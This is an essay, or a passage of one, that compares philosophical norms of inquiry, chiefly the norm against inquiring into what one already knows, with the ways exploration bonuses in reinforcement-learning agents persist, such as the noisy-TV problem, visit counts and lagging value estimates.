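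### Belief, sureness and improvement

If knowing an answer makes inquiry improper, perhaps believing one does too. Friedman proposed this stronger norm in 2019. Her argument, as Sapir and van Elswyk recount it, compares three stories about a fictional detective, Inspector Morse. In one, he investigates a doctor's murder in the ordinary way and wonders who did it. In another, Morse committed the murder himself and only pretends to investigate, so it is hard to see how he could coherently wonder who did it. In the third, Morse is innocent, but an old enemy has implanted false memories of the crime in his mind. He believes he is the murderer but can't know it, because it's false, yet it would be just as strange for him to wonder who did it.

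Sapir and van Elswyk reply that this Morse has good reason to think that he knows, and that the ignorance norm already explains why it would be improper for him to wonder. They also give cases where it is fine to inquire into something one believes. Hannah needs to pay in a cheque on Sunday, and she remembers that the bank was open on a Sunday some time ago. When a friend asks whether it will be open, she says that she believes so but is about to check the bank's website because a lot depends on it. She still believes it, and there is nothing wrong with her checking. A defender of the stronger norm might say that Hannah is only fairly confident and doesn't fully believe it, but then the norm would apply to fewer people than it seemed to.

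Jeremy Goodman and Ben Holguín proposed a different norm in 2022, that one ought not to inquire into a question while sure of the answer. Under this norm, Deming can check her door if she knows she locked it but isn't sure. Haziza objects that being sure, as they understand it, doesn't require complete certainty. If a lot depended on the door, Deming might be sure and still want to be surer, and it would be odd to allow her to check when she isn't sure but not when she wants to be surer.

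Other philosophers conclude that there is no particular state at which a person ought to stop inquiring. They think inquiry aims at epistemic improvement, meaning any better grasp of a question, including greater confidence and better reasons. Falbo (2024), in *Inquiry for the Mistaken and Confused*, proposes that one may not inquire into a question if it is rational to be sure that inquiring would bring no such improvement.

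The four norms give different verdicts on someone who goes back to check her door:

| Norm | She believes it is locked, but neither knows nor is sure | She knows, but isn't sure | She knows and is sure, but could be more certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inquiry while believing | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| Ignorance norm | Doesn't forbid | Forbids | Forbids |
| No inquiry while sure | Doesn't forbid | Doesn't forbid | Forbids |
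| Epistemic improvement | Doesn't forbid | Doesn't forbid | Doesn't forbid |

The improvement norm handles the checkers best, but it rules out very little. Someone who has pressed button B of the two-button box a thousand times can still expect one more press to teach her a tiny amount about how often it gives green. That she has better things to do might explain what is wrong with pressing it again, but it doesn't explain why "I know how often it gives green, but I wonder how often it does" sounds wrong even from someone with a free afternoon. Woodard suggests that people usually claim to know something in order to justify not looking into it further, so the listener expects a reason for going on. Giving a reason makes sentences about checking sound better, but it doesn't seem to help sentences about curiosity.

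### Does the norm follow from the aim of inquiry?

Many philosophers think that inquiry aims at knowledge, and the ignorance norm seems to follow from this. Sapir and van Elswyk argue that a norm against combining two things needs an explanation. For example, one shouldn't drink and drive because drinking impairs driving. They think the ignorance norm holds because once a person knows the answer, her inquiry has achieved its purpose and there is no point in continuing it. Belief often falls short of knowledge, so this reasoning wouldn't support a norm against inquiring while believing.

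Haziza shows that the argument needs an extra premise: if an activity has an aim, one ought not to continue it once the aim has been achieved. His counterexample is a professor who wants every student in the room to hear an important announcement, and repeats it to be safe. Everyone heard it the first time, so she had already achieved her aim, but she did nothing wrong by repeating it. It doesn't help to say that her aim was to be sure they had heard, because she wanted them to hear, even though she would stop only once she was sure.

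The example suggests that one should stop pursuing an aim when one is sure of having achieved it, which may be after one achieves it. A person could therefore aim at knowledge, reach it without being sure that she has, and reasonably keep inquiring. Haziza points out that one can accept knowledge as the aim of inquiry and still reject the ignorance norm.

If the argument for the ignorance norm starts from the desire to know, it still works best for people who are aware that they know the answer. Sapir and van Elswyk say that it is incoherent to go on having a desire after it has been fulfilled. But people often do this coherently when they don't know that the desire has been fulfilled. A man may still want a letter to arrive when it is already lying on his doormat. He would be incoherent if he picked up the letter, read it, and went on wanting it to arrive.

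Brown argues in *Knowledge, inquiry and dogmatism* that taking knowledge as the aim of inquiry also seems to support a kind of dogmatism, on which someone who knows the answer should turn down further evidence. They already have what they were after, and new evidence might mislead them and make them lose that knowledge. Brown considers several ways of avoiding this conclusion and rejects them.

These difficulties don't refute the norm, because it doesn't have to rest on an aim. Friedman's main argument in 2017 concerned conflicting attitudes, although she also wrote that we open questions in order to come to know. Haziza describes Friedman's *The aim of inquiry?* (2024) as a more sceptical discussion of that aim. Daniel Friedman, a different philosopher, argues in *Intentions and Inquiry* (2025) that norms requiring ignorance can be reformulated and defended through the rational constraints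 on intention. The idea is promising, since it seems irrational to intend to post a letter you believe you have already posted. But the irrationality in that example depends on your belief, so a norm built on it might apply to people who think they know rather than to people who know.

### Knowing that there is an answer

An inquirer can also know too little to inquire properly. Willard-Kyle (2023) argues in *The Knowledge Norm for Inquiry* that one ought to inquire into a question only if one knows that it has a true answer. The evidence again includes an odd sentence: "I don't know if anyone ate the cake, but who ate it?" The speaker should first find out whether anyone ate it. Under both this norm and the ignorance norm, a proper inquirer knows that the question has an answer but not what it is.

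The proposal responds partly to an old puzzle from Plato's *Meno*. If you know the answer to a question, you can't learn anything by asking it, and if you don't know the answer, you won't recognise it when you get it, so it seems nobody can learn by asking. The usual reply is that an inquirer needs some knowledge to start with. Haziza suggests that she may also need to be able to recognise a correct answer. If Ben wants to find the prime factors of 105 on his own but can't multiply, he could consider 3, 5 and 7 without realising that they are the factors.

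Some questions have no true answer. Friedman's example is what colour Thomas Jefferson's Ferrari was, and anyone who realises that he never had one should stop wondering about its colour. Willard-Kyle's norm is much stricter, because it also forbids inquiring into a question that has a true answer if the inquirer doesn't know that it has one. This would rule out much useful inquiry, since people who ask who won a game that never took place often learn by asking that there was no game. Falbo similarly rejects norms against inquiring into questions without true answers, because she thinks they are too restrictive for people, who are all sometimes mistaken or confused.

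### What counts as a breach

To breach the ignorance norm, someone must have an interrogative attitude towards a question and know its answer at the same time.

Behaviour alone doesn't show that someone is inquiring into a particular question. Friedman imagines a detective who gets decisive but illegal evidence that Alice rigged an election. The detective now knows that Alice did it, but she can't use the evidence in court, so she keeps interviewing people as before. Friedman says the detective is no longer inquiring into whether Alice rigged the election, except perhaps on behalf of the police force, which still lacks the kind of evidence it needs. The detective's own question may now be where to find a reliable witness, which she doesn't know. We have to identify which question a person is asking before we can say whether she knows its answer.

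Knowing the answer takes more than confidence. If the Morse with implanted memories wondered who killed the doctor, he might be acting improperly from his own point of view, but he wouldn't breach the norm, because he doesn't know who did it. A partial answer isn't enough either, so someone who has learned that one of two people ate the cake can properly wonder which. Friedman sets aside people who know a fact without realising that it answers their question, and it is unclear what the norm implies for them.

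To breach the norm, a person must also know the answer at the same time as she is curious about it. Woodard describes a man who in 2010 believed that Mauna Kea was the tallest mountain in the world. By 2020 he has no view and doesn't remember having had one, so he looks it up. He doesn't breach the norm, because whatever he knew in 2010 is gone. Friedman does breach it when she wonders why Alice missed the talk, because she still knows about Paris and will remember it the next day. A woman who learned this morning who won last night's game would breach the norm if she were still curious this afternoon about who won it, but not if she were curious about who will win tonight.

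## Why a bonus continues after the answer is known

Designers usually want an exploration bonus to fade as the agent learns, but an agent can keep earning one from a button long after it has learned how the button works. At least five mechanisms can cause this. The agent still has something to learn in only some of these cases, so whether the bonus's persistence is a fault depends on the cause.

### Randomness that no model can remove

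Suppose the forward model has learned everything it can about button B of the two-button box. If 1 stands for green and 0 for red, its best guess is 0.5. Either colour is 0.5 away from that guess, so the squared error stays at 0.25 however many times the agent presses the button. The formula of Pathak and colleagues halves this, so each press earns 0.125 when the scaling factor is 1. Button A's error falls towards zero. For a third button that gave green three times in four, a perfect model's squared error would average 0.19, so an agent choosing among all three would settle on B, the least predictable.

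An agent whose bonus is its surprise still earns 1 bit per press of B, even with a perfect model of B. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that, in general, the average bonus under a perfect model equals the entropy of what happens next, so the agent will look for the most random events it can find. Engineers call this the noisy-TV problem, after an imaginary agent that comes across a television showing static and stays there.

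In another experiment, an agent had to find the goal in a nine-room maze, starting in the room furthest from it. It could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing, and it got a reward only for reaching the goal. Without a bonus, it never got there. With a prediction-error bonus, it usually learned to get there every time. Adding a television to the maze, and an action that switched it to a random channel, made learning drastically slower. Some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently if the run was long enough.

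One of the two kinds of agent in this test used the encoder that Pathak and colleagues had designed to leave out irrelevant things such as leaves in a breeze. The television slowed that agent too, probably because the agent held the remote control. The channel changes only when the agent presses the remote, so an encoder trained to identify the agent's actions can use the picture and would tend to record it.

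Burda and colleagues built the maze because they hadn't seen this problem in ordinary video games. Later that year, while testing random network distillation, they saw it in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent that had to forecast the next screen got stuck between two rooms because the game sometimes repeated the agent's last action instead of carrying out the new one. Near a doorway, the agent could therefore never predict whether one more step would take it through.

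### A model that can't learn the rule, or forgets it

A bonus can also persist because of the learner's limits. The button that strictly alternates between green and red is an example. If the lamp goes dark between presses and the forward model receives only the current screen, the model cannot determine which colour came last. Its best prediction is 0.5 and its squared error is 0.25 on every press, as for button B. If the designer added the previous colour to the model's input, the error could fall to zero.

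Burda and colleagues list four sources of prediction error: too few similar examples, randomness, a model that is too simple or lacks information, and training that fails to find the model's best settings. Only the first makes the error a good guide to what is unfamiliar. Their random target network never changes, and the predictor could in principle copy it, so randomness and a model that is too simple are ruled out as sources.

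Even so, their agent often returned to danger. Once it was collecting every reward it could reliably get, it would jump back and forth over a moving skull, step between laser gates, and get on and off disappearing bridges. One possible explanation they offer is that such positions are hard to reach, so the agent's experience contained too few examples of them for the predictor. A human player learns what a skull does after a death or two, but the predictor has to copy an arbitrary list of numbers for screens that show the agent in mid-air above a skull, and it may need many of those screens.

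The bonus can also fade too soon. According to *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023), the random-network bonus disappears over time because the predictor becomes good enough at copying the target.

A predictor can also lose what it has learned. *Amplifying the Imitation Effect for Reinforcement Learning of UCAV's Mission Execution* (2019), a paper on unmanned combat aircraft, points out that the random-network predictor learns mainly about places the agent visited recently. Its errors about older places can rise again, and the agent then treats those places as new. Suppose a model's guess for button A has reached 0.95, a squared error of 0.0025, and the agent then presses B a thousand times. Both guesses depend on the same network weights, so the guess for A might drift down to 0.7. The squared error would then be 0.09, 36 times as large, although the button hasn't changed. The bonus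 returns because the model has lost part of the answer. The paper's remedy is to store old examples and keep training the predictor on them.

### Counting visits

Some bonuses depend only on how often the agent has been somewhere. A common choice is one divided by the square root of the number of visits, so the first press of button A earns 1, the fourth earns 0.5 and the hundredth earns 0.1. Suppose a user has heard that A is either fair or always green, with even odds. After ten green lights, the user is 99.9 percent sure that A is always green, yet 73 percent of the total bonus for the first hundred presses comes after the tenth.

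The square root is justified because the typical error in a proportion estimated from repeated presses shrinks as one over the square root of the number of presses. For button B, the error is 0.05 after a hundred presses. A count is therefore a reasonable stand-in for uncertainty about how often a random button gives green, but a poor one for A, because it doesn't include what the presses showed. The hundredth press earns a bonus of 0.1 whether the previous 99 all gave the same colour or a mixture.

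If the program counts how often each screen has appeared instead of how often the agent has pressed each button, the bonus stays higher for the button with random results. A hundred presses of A show the green screen a hundred times, which lowers its bonus to 0.1. A hundred presses of B show each colour about fifty times, so the bonus for either colour is still about 0.14.

Viteri and colleagues show this effect in their alarm machine, which has a display that can produce four different observations. If the agent counts observations and adds up its bonuses over 64 steps or more, every policy with the highest total gives up the early answer about the alarm and keeps the display running. If the agent adds up its bonuses forever, every policy's total is infinite because the bonuses shrink too slowly.

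Empowerment is a bonus for how much influence the agent's actions have on what it will observe. It stays at 1 bit whenever the display is about to respond, because pressing a different button would still change the digit. The bonus need not fade, because knowing exactly what a button does doesn't reduce the button's effect.

### A value estimate that lags behind

Even if a bonus stops completely, the agent may carry on, because it acts on its value estimates, which fall gradually. Suppose the estimate for button A is 1 when the bonus drops to zero, and each press moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward just received. The estimate is 0.9 after one press, 0.81 after two and still 0.35 after ten. An agent with an alternative worth 0.2 would press A sixteen times before switching.

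Estimates for places on the way to the button lag even further. Suppose the agent walks down a corridor to reach A, and on each trip the corridor's estimate moves a tenth of the way towards A's current estimate. If both start at 1, the corridor's estimate is still 0.74 after ten trips, because A's estimate was itself out of date on each trip. A simple agent also updates its estimate for an action only when it takes that action. If something else attracts the agent just as the bonus stops, the estimate for A stays at 1, and the agent may return to A much later as a result.

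*Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) lists the persistence of bonuses among the drawbacks of adding them to the task reward. The agent comes to favour actions that earned high bonuses in the past, and a bonus for reaching a new area remains in the value estimate. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* adds that a lasting bonus in effect changes the task, so the agent may learn a policy that isn't the best for the original one. Designers can reduce the bonus's weight over time, but it then ends on a schedule, whether or not the agent has finished learning.

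Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, address the lag directly. A count bonus is hard for an agent to learn from because the same action in the same place gives a smaller bonus each time. They therefore include the counts, or similar summaries for other bonuses, in what the agent observes. Button A after one press and button A after a hundred presses are then different situations, each with its own fixed bonus, and the agent can learn that the later one is worth little. This improved several kinds of exploration bonus in tasks that included navigating three-dimensional spaces.

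### Bonuses that grow back

Some designers want the bonus to return. In Dyna-Q+, a method devised by Richard Sutton, the agent plans with a model of its environment and adds a bonus for actions it hasn't tried lately. The bonus is a small constant times the square root of the time since the agent last took the action. With a constant of 0.01, the bonus is 0.1 after 100 steps and 1 after 10,000. If the agent's usual activity is worth 0.2, it will return to button A after about 400 steps. Pressing A resets the bonus to zero, and after about 400 more steps the agent will return again, even if A has given green every time.

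Ady and colleagues explain why such checks can make sense. A bonus that only declines is enough for checking estimates if the environment stays the same. If the environment can change, a pattern may change completely while the agent is elsewhere, so the agent has to go back regularly. Suppose that at every step there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody rewires button A to behave like button B. After 400 steps, the agent no longer knows how A works. The probability that A still always gives green is only 67 percent, and a press would give the agent 0.32 bits of information about whether it does.

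An agent seeking information about a changeable world would therefore go back too. But the Dyna-Q+ bonus depends only on how long ago the agent last tried an action in a given state, so it grows just as fast in a world where the wiring never changes.

### How information gain declines

How an information-gain bonus declines depends on the question. Suppose the question is whether a button is fair or always green. A red light brings the bonus to exactly zero, because the button is then certainly fair and no later press can change that. If the button is always green, the bonus shrinks but never reaches zero. The expected gain is 0.311 bits before the first press, 0.005 after ten greens and about 0.00001 after twenty, by which point it roughly halves with each press.

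If the question is the exact probability of green, the decline is much slower. After *n* presses, the person's beliefs about the probability form a hump around the proportion of greens she has seen, and its width is proportional to 1/√n. The entropy of such a hump rises and falls with the logarithm of its width, so it equals a constant minus ½ ln n. The expected gain from one more press is therefore about

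½ ln(n + 1) − ½ ln n = ½ ln(1 + 1/n) ≈ 1/(2n)

The gain is measured in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits. After a hundred presses of B, fifty of them green, the approximation gives 0.005 nats and an exact calculation gives 0.0049. The gain keeps shrinking with more presses but never reaches zero.

The table shows the bonus for pressing button B after different numbers of presses, assuming that half of the lights so far have been green.

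| Bonus | After 10 presses | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error of a perfect model | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One over the square root of the number of presses | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Expected information about the exact probability, in nats | 0.040 | 0.0049 | 0.0005 |
| Expected information about whether B is fair or always green | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A designer could make the question about the exact probability easier to settle by dividing the range into a hundred bands and asking which band is right. This works badly for B, because its probability of one half lies exactly on the border between two bands. The agent's answer could keep switching between them however long it pressed.

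Rescaling the bonus, a common engineering step, can also cancel its decline. Houthooft and colleagues divide their bonus by a typical recent value. If button B were the only thing in the world, the thousandth press would yield about 0.0005 nats, but so would the presses just before it, so dividing would give a value close to 1. The agent would keep receiving a bonus of ordinary size for learning almost nothing. Burda and colleagues divide their bonus by a running estimate of how much the agent's total bonuses vary, because raw prediction errors differ greatly between games and between stages of training.

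### Remedies for the noisy television

According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the noisy-TV problem emerged soon after Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed using prediction errors as rewards in 1991. The first remedy was to reward decreases in prediction error over time, which researchers now call learning progress. Static should then earn no reward, because predictions of it don't improve.

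Learning progress is hard to measure, however. In the simplest version, which *Curiosity-Critic* describes, the program compares the model's error on an event before and after training on that event. Suppose the model's guess for button B is 0.5, the light turns green, and training moves the guess a tenth of the way towards 1, to 0.55. The squared error on that green light falls from 0.25 to 0.2025, so the agent gets a bonus of 0.0475. But 0.55 is a worse guess than 0.5, and the average error on the next press will be 0.2525. If the model keeps taking steps of a tenth, the bonus is always 19 percent of the squared error, so it never fades for B. It would fade if the steps became smaller during training.

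*Curiosity-Critic* adds a second network, the critic, which learns to estimate how much error will remain in each situation after training. The bonus is the current error minus this estimate, so for B it should be close to zero. Learning how hard something is to predict is easier than predicting it, so the critic can steer the agent away from noise before the model is fully trained. In a deliberately minimal grid world that mixed learnable and random events, this method trained models faster and to higher accuracy than bonuses for prediction error, visit counts or random network distillation. The comparison left out methods that use several models, and the result is weak evidence of how the method would do in a richer world.

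The critic's estimate also includes errors that the model could never remove because of its own limits. With the alternating button and a model that can't see the last colour, the bonus would fade to about zero. The agent would avoid many useless presses, but it wouldn't have found the rule.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) measures a model's progress on new events rather than on events it has just trained on. One network learns to predict the logarithm of the error that the previous version of the model would make. The bonus is this prediction minus the logarithm of the current version's error on a new event. For B, both versions have a squared error of 0.25, so the bonus is zero. If the guess for A has improved from 0.8 to 0.9, the squared error has fallen from 0.04 to 0.01, and the bonus is ln 4, or 1.39. Because of the logarithm, improving from 0.98 to 0.99 also earns 1.39.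 In principle, a perfectly regular button could keep earning bonuses for ever smaller refinements until the network could improve no further.

One test of the method used pictures of handwritten digits. A picture of a zero was always followed by the same picture, and a picture of a one was followed by a random digit from two to nine. The bonus reached zero after about 150 steps in both cases. An older method that tries to estimate the noise directly took about 400 steps, and a method that rewards dissimilarity from earlier states kept giving higher bonuses for the random pictures.

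In another test, a car in a valley could choose an action that froze its real position and produced random readings. The table gives the share of a hundred zones that each agent visited during training, averaged over five runs.

| Source of the bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (Hou and colleagues) | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
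| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error with the encoder of Pathak and colleagues | 90.9% | 12.8% |

The encoder did very badly when the agent controlled the noise, as the example of the television with the remote control suggests it would. Models that disagree did better but still lost a third of their coverage. Their predictions about noise should eventually agree, as Joseph and colleagues explain, but that takes time. The learning-progress agent lost the least coverage. However, it explored less than four of its six rivals did when there was no noise, and its lead over the disagreeing models in the noisy version is smaller than the spread between its own runs.

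In *Montezuma's Revenge*, Hou and colleagues' bonus declined as the agent ran out of new things to learn, and jumped when the agent entered a new area after about 20 million steps. A bonus for learning should behave this way.

Other remedies reduce the noise without removing it. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) trains a model to separate the unpredictable part of an event from the rest, and rewards the agent only for errors in predicting the rest. When the game interfered with the agent's controls, the bonus became very small but did not reach zero, because the separation was imperfect. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* subtracts a penalty for noise but removes it where the agent is likely to learn something soon afterwards. An agent with this bonus could walk past the television to reach an unexplored room.

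According to *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026), training an encoder that keeps a surprise bonus from responding to noise is still an open problem. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) compares many bonuses by how useful the resulting model is for later tasks, which seems a better test than how much of the environment the agent has visited. An agent in front of a television may see thousands of different pictures and still have a poor model of the rest of the house.

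### People drawn back to a random place

Researchers had long believed that people aren't prone to the noisy-TV problem. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues tested this in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (2025) by having people explore a network of 61 pictures on a screen. Each picture had three disks under it, and clicking one led to another picture. The network had four kinds of pictures: three goals, six on the path to them, two traps, and fifty in a random part. From the fourth picture on the path, one disk led to a random picture among the fifty. At each of those fifty, one disk always led back to the path, and the other two led to another of the fifty at random.

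Participants had to reach a goal five times. They knew the three goals paid 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but they didn't know that they would almost certainly reach the same one every time. That goal paid 2 francs for some, 3 for others and 4 for the rest. The researchers analysed data from 57 of the 63 participants.

While searching for the first goal, people learned to avoid the traps but spent more and more time in the random part. Those whose goal paid 2 francs kept exploring afterwards, and their searches were no shorter in the fifth round than in the second. Some of those whose goal paid 4 francs also went back to the random part, though less often. They had nothing to gain from this because they had already found the best goal.

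When asked afterwards to draw the connections between pictures, 30 of the 57 correctly drew the whole path from the traps to the last picture before the goals, so they hadn't simply got lost. Some also drew a link from the path to one of the random pictures even though they had never made that move, which suggests they understood how the random part worked.

Modirshanechi and colleagues then fitted learning agents with different bonuses to people's choices. An agent that sought novelty, meaning pictures it had rarely seen, matched the choices best, followed by one that sought information gain. An agent that sought surprise did worse. In the fifth round, the novelty model predicted more than 60 percent of individual clicks, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. The model has about 30 adjustable parameters, and Modirshanechi and colleagues present it as a summary of what people did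 rather than a theory of how people think.

Novelty in this sense is close to a visit count, and a bonus based on that count fades slowly in a random place with many pictures. After a hundred visits to the random part, someone has seen each of its fifty pictures about twice, so a bonus of one over the square root of the count would still be about 0.7. A hundred visits to a single picture would bring it down to 0.1. The same arithmetic may help explain why people scroll through social media for so long, a comparison the researchers make.

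The people whose goal paid 2 francs knew that better goals existed, so they had good reason to keep looking. They may have understood the random part and still wondered where the 4-franc goal was. The clearest evidence of people exploring after they had nothing left to find therefore comes from the 4-franc group. The researchers excluded four people, three of them from that group, for taking more than three times as many actions as their group's average, which the researchers took as a sign of inattention. If those three were fascinated by the random pictures instead, the published figures understate how strongly such a place can hold people's attention.

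## Whether a continuing bonus breaks the ignorance norm

An agent that presses one button ten thousand times for its bonus seems to break the ignorance norm, assuming it has an interrogative attitude towards some question. Whether it does is hard to settle, so it makes sense to grant this for now and see how many apparent violations are real.

### The verdicts if the agent has a question

The table gives the most plausible question for each of the five causes of persistence, assuming that whatever keeps the agent pressing counts as an interest in some question. One cause has two rows because a model that never learned a rule differs from one that learned it and then lost it.

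| Why the agent keeps pressing | Question at issue | Does the agent know the answer? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button B is random and the bonus is prediction error | What colour will this press give? | Not until the light comes on | No breach |
| The model can't learn the alternating button's rule | How does this button work? | No | No breach |
| The model has forgotten button A's rule | How does A work? | Not any more | No breach |
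| The bonus depends on the number of visits | How does A work? | Yes, if it also has a good model of A | Breach |
| The value estimate for A lags behind | How does A work? | Yes, if it also has a good model of A | Breach |
| The bonus grows back with time | Does A still work as it did? | Only if it knows that nobody has changed the wiring | Breach if it knows this, otherwise none |

When the predictor's guess for button A has drifted, the agent no longer has the rule. Friedman, by contrast, still had the answer in her memory while she wondered why Alice had missed the talk. The designer may have saved an older copy of the network on a disk, but the agent doesn't know what is in that copy, just as a person doesn't know everything she once wrote in a diary she hasn't opened for years. The forgetful agent therefore complies with the norm although it explores worse than an agent that remembers,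 so compliance is a poor measure of how well an agent explores.

The two plain verdicts of "breach" apply only if the agent has a model that has learned A's rule, and its visit count or stored value keeps driving it regardless of what the model predicts. An agent with only visit counts and value estimates stores no colours, so it can't know how A works however often it presses.

### A new question with every press

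Button B is the standard example of a bonus that never ends, and it is the easiest case to defend. An agent that has pressed it a thousand times knows that it gives green about half the time. That knowledge doesn't rule out or favour any colour for the next press, so it isn't even a partial answer to the question of what the next press will give. The agent learns the answer when the light comes on, and then moves on to another press whose colour it doesn't know, so it never wants to find out a colour it already knows.

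Receiving the bonus just after the light comes on, when the agent has the answer, does not break the ignorance norm, because the bonus at that moment corresponds to the pleasure of finding out. The agent's value estimate is what moved it to press, and it did so before the agent knew the colour.

People and animals also stay curious about outcomes whose odds they know, without seeming confused. A football supporter may know that her team wins half its home games and still wonder whether it will win on Saturday. According to *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity*, pigeons, like monkeys, will give something up for early news of a reward they can't influence. It would be strange to say that a pigeon shouldn't care about the news because it knows the odds.

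An agent whose bonus is its surprise can't earn a bonus for an answer its model already had. If the model gave the true colour a probability of 1, the bonus would be log₂(1/1), which is zero. The agent therefore obeys the ignorance norm automatically for questions about outcomes. With button A, for example, a good predictor's bonus disappears along with its questions about the button.

There is an exception when the knowledge is in a different part of the agent. Take the button that strictly alternates between red and green, and suppose the forward model sees only the dark screen between presses, while the policy network can remember the last colour. If a task rewards the agent for green lights, the policy could learn to press again quickly after a red light and linger on a green one. The policy would in effect know which colour was due, but the forward model still couldn't predict it, so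 each press would keep earning a bonus. This is much like the woman who knows where her keys are but can't bring it to mind.

Even if B's endless bonus breaks no norm of ignorance, something still seems wrong with an agent that sits in front of a random television. Haziza discusses a principle of Friedman's that helps explain the fault. If you ought to settle a question, you ought to take the necessary means to settling it. Someone with little time to count a building's windows shouldn't stop to form opinions about the people in the street, even if the evidence for those opinions is excellent. An agent whose job is to find the way out of a maze fails in this way when it stays with the television. Haziza thinks that such a requirement is practical if the reason for finding out is practical, which seems right here. The complaint is that the agent has a job to do, so an agent with no job, in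 a house containing only the television, would be harder to criticise.

### How finely the rule question is cut

Suppose instead that the agent's question about button B is how often it gives green. Whether the agent knows the answer depends on how precise the answer must be. The typical error in the observed proportion is about 1.6 percentage points after 1,000 presses and about 0.5 after 10,000. If the answer must be exact, the agent never gets a complete answer and can keep pressing forever without breaking the norm. If the question is whether B is fair or always green, one red light settles it, and an information-gain bonus for that question stops immediately.

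An exactly computed information-gain bonus can therefore lead an agent to break the ignorance norm only when the agent knows the answer without being certain of it. After ten greens in a row from button A, one more press is still worth 0.005 bits to an agent choosing between "fair" and "always green". By ordinary standards it knows, so pressing again would break both the ignorance norm and the norm against inquiring while sure. On the view that inquiry aims at any epistemic improvement, it may continue. This is the same disagreement as the one over Deming and her locked door, but here the bonus is so small that almost anything else in the box would outweigh it. The disagreement matters more if the designer rescales the bonus, since the agent may then work as hard for the last 0.005 bits as it did for the first 0.311.

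### The trash collector's position

All of this assumed that the agent has an attitude towards a question, which one could deny. Friedman compares a detective with a trash collector who picks up the same items at a crime scene. The detective is inquiring into who committed the crime because she picks them up in order to find out. The trash collector has no such aim, so he isn't inquiring and can't break a norm of inquiry. A learning agent's policy seems to be in the trash collector's position. Its training pushes it towards reward, and it would do anything else that earned the same amount.

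Denying that a continuing bonus breaks the ignorance norm requires claiming that the agent isn't pursuing information, only a number that happens to go with it. The denial doesn't assume that norms of inquiry apply only to sophisticated thinkers. Friedman's *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, which calls these norms "zetetic", describes us as inquirers even as animals, meaning creatures in pursuit of information.

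The comparison gives different results for different agents. Suppose someone confesses and the evidence is conclusive. The detective stops investigating, while the trash collector carries on because there is still trash on the ground. An agent that plans by expected information gain behaves like the detective. If its model learns A's rule from a recording, it leaves A alone the next time it plans. An agent with a count bonus behaves like the trash collector, because the recording doesn't change its count. So the denial looks right for count bonuses but wrong as a claim about exploration bonuses in general.

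A broader objection is that no machine of this kind has beliefs or desires. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) address this issue for large language models by examining their internal representations and their dispositions to act. They argue that language models satisfy key conditions from several philosophical theories of representation. An agent exploring a maze is a different sort of program and would have to be assessed separately. But the assessment would examine the same two things, and a forward model trained to predict what happens next is at least a plausible candidate for a representation.

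### Knowing in one part and pressing with another

Someone who thinks agents sometimes break the norm can point out that an agent can break Friedman's version without being aware of it. An agent whose model has learned A's rule, but whose bonus or value estimate still draws it to A, seems both to know the rule and to be curious about it.

Friedman also reports, from the psychology of question answering, that people first judge whether the answer is likely to be in memory already. If they think it is, they look for it there. Otherwise, they start trying to find it out. The program computes a count bonus without checking the model, so the agent would breach the ignorance norm systematically, whereas people do so only occasionally, by mistake.

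A continuing bonus may not break the norm, because a visit count may not be about A's rule. The count ignores what the lights showed, so it can't distinguish one possible answer from another. The most natural question for it to be about is "How many times have I pressed this?" But the agent's counter always has the answer to that, even before the first press, when the answer is none. Every press would then breach the norm, including the first, which is absurd. The table has "breach" in that row because we supplied the agent with a sensible question.

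A defender could answer that people's interest also fades with mere familiarity. People in Modirshanechi and colleagues' experiment seemed to seek rarely seen pictures, and nobody concludes that they had no questions. That is fair, but we have other grounds for thinking people have questions, because they can tell us what they are wondering.

Stored values do better than counts. Suppose the agent's bonus was information about A's rule, and its value estimate for A is still high after the model has learned the rule. The estimate is then an outdated forecast of information about A. The agent is like the man who still wants a letter to arrive when it is already on his doormat. But he stops wanting this as soon as he sees the letter, while the agent keeps pressing for a while after it is shown the answer.

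The best example may be the agent that faces the alternating button, whose policy remembers the last colour but whose forward model doesn't. If an engineer connected the policy's memory to the forward model, the errors would vanish and so would the bonus. The same thing happens to Friedman when she remembers about Paris. In both cases the answer was already there but wasn't reaching the part that needed it, and the agent stops looking once it does. Anyone who accepts that forgetful people break the norm, and that this agent has a question, should probably accept that the agent breaks the norm too.

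### Whether it was curiosity to begin with

One can instead argue that a state that outlasts the answer was never curiosity. When Ann goes back to look at Bob's painting for pleasure, nobody accuses her of improper curiosity, because she isn't curious. Perhaps the agent that keeps pressing A is likewise only enjoying its bonus.

Haziza holds that a curious animal must be able to detect its own ignorance. An agent that behaves the same before and after its model learns A's rule shows no sign that it can detect its ignorance of A. By his standard, we had no reason to think it wanted to know about A, even before its model learned the rule.

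Archer considers the suggestion that Beth, who has forgotten where her keys are, isn't really wondering, since wondering must be able to take someone from ignorance to knowledge. He replies that it would then be impossible to wonder about what one knows, and a norm against something impossible makes no sense. The same difficulty arises for machines. If a state that outlasts the answer never counts as curiosity, then curiosity can never outlast the answer, and there is no ignorance norm for an agent to break or keep.

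The claim has to be narrower. Perhaps a state isn't curiosity if it would continue even once the answer was known. This test doesn't rule out Beth's wondering, which ends when she remembers the tennis bag. It does rule out Ann's wish to see the painting again, and also a count bonus, which falls by the same amount whatever the model has learned. The stored value is an intermediate case because it does end, but for the wrong reason.

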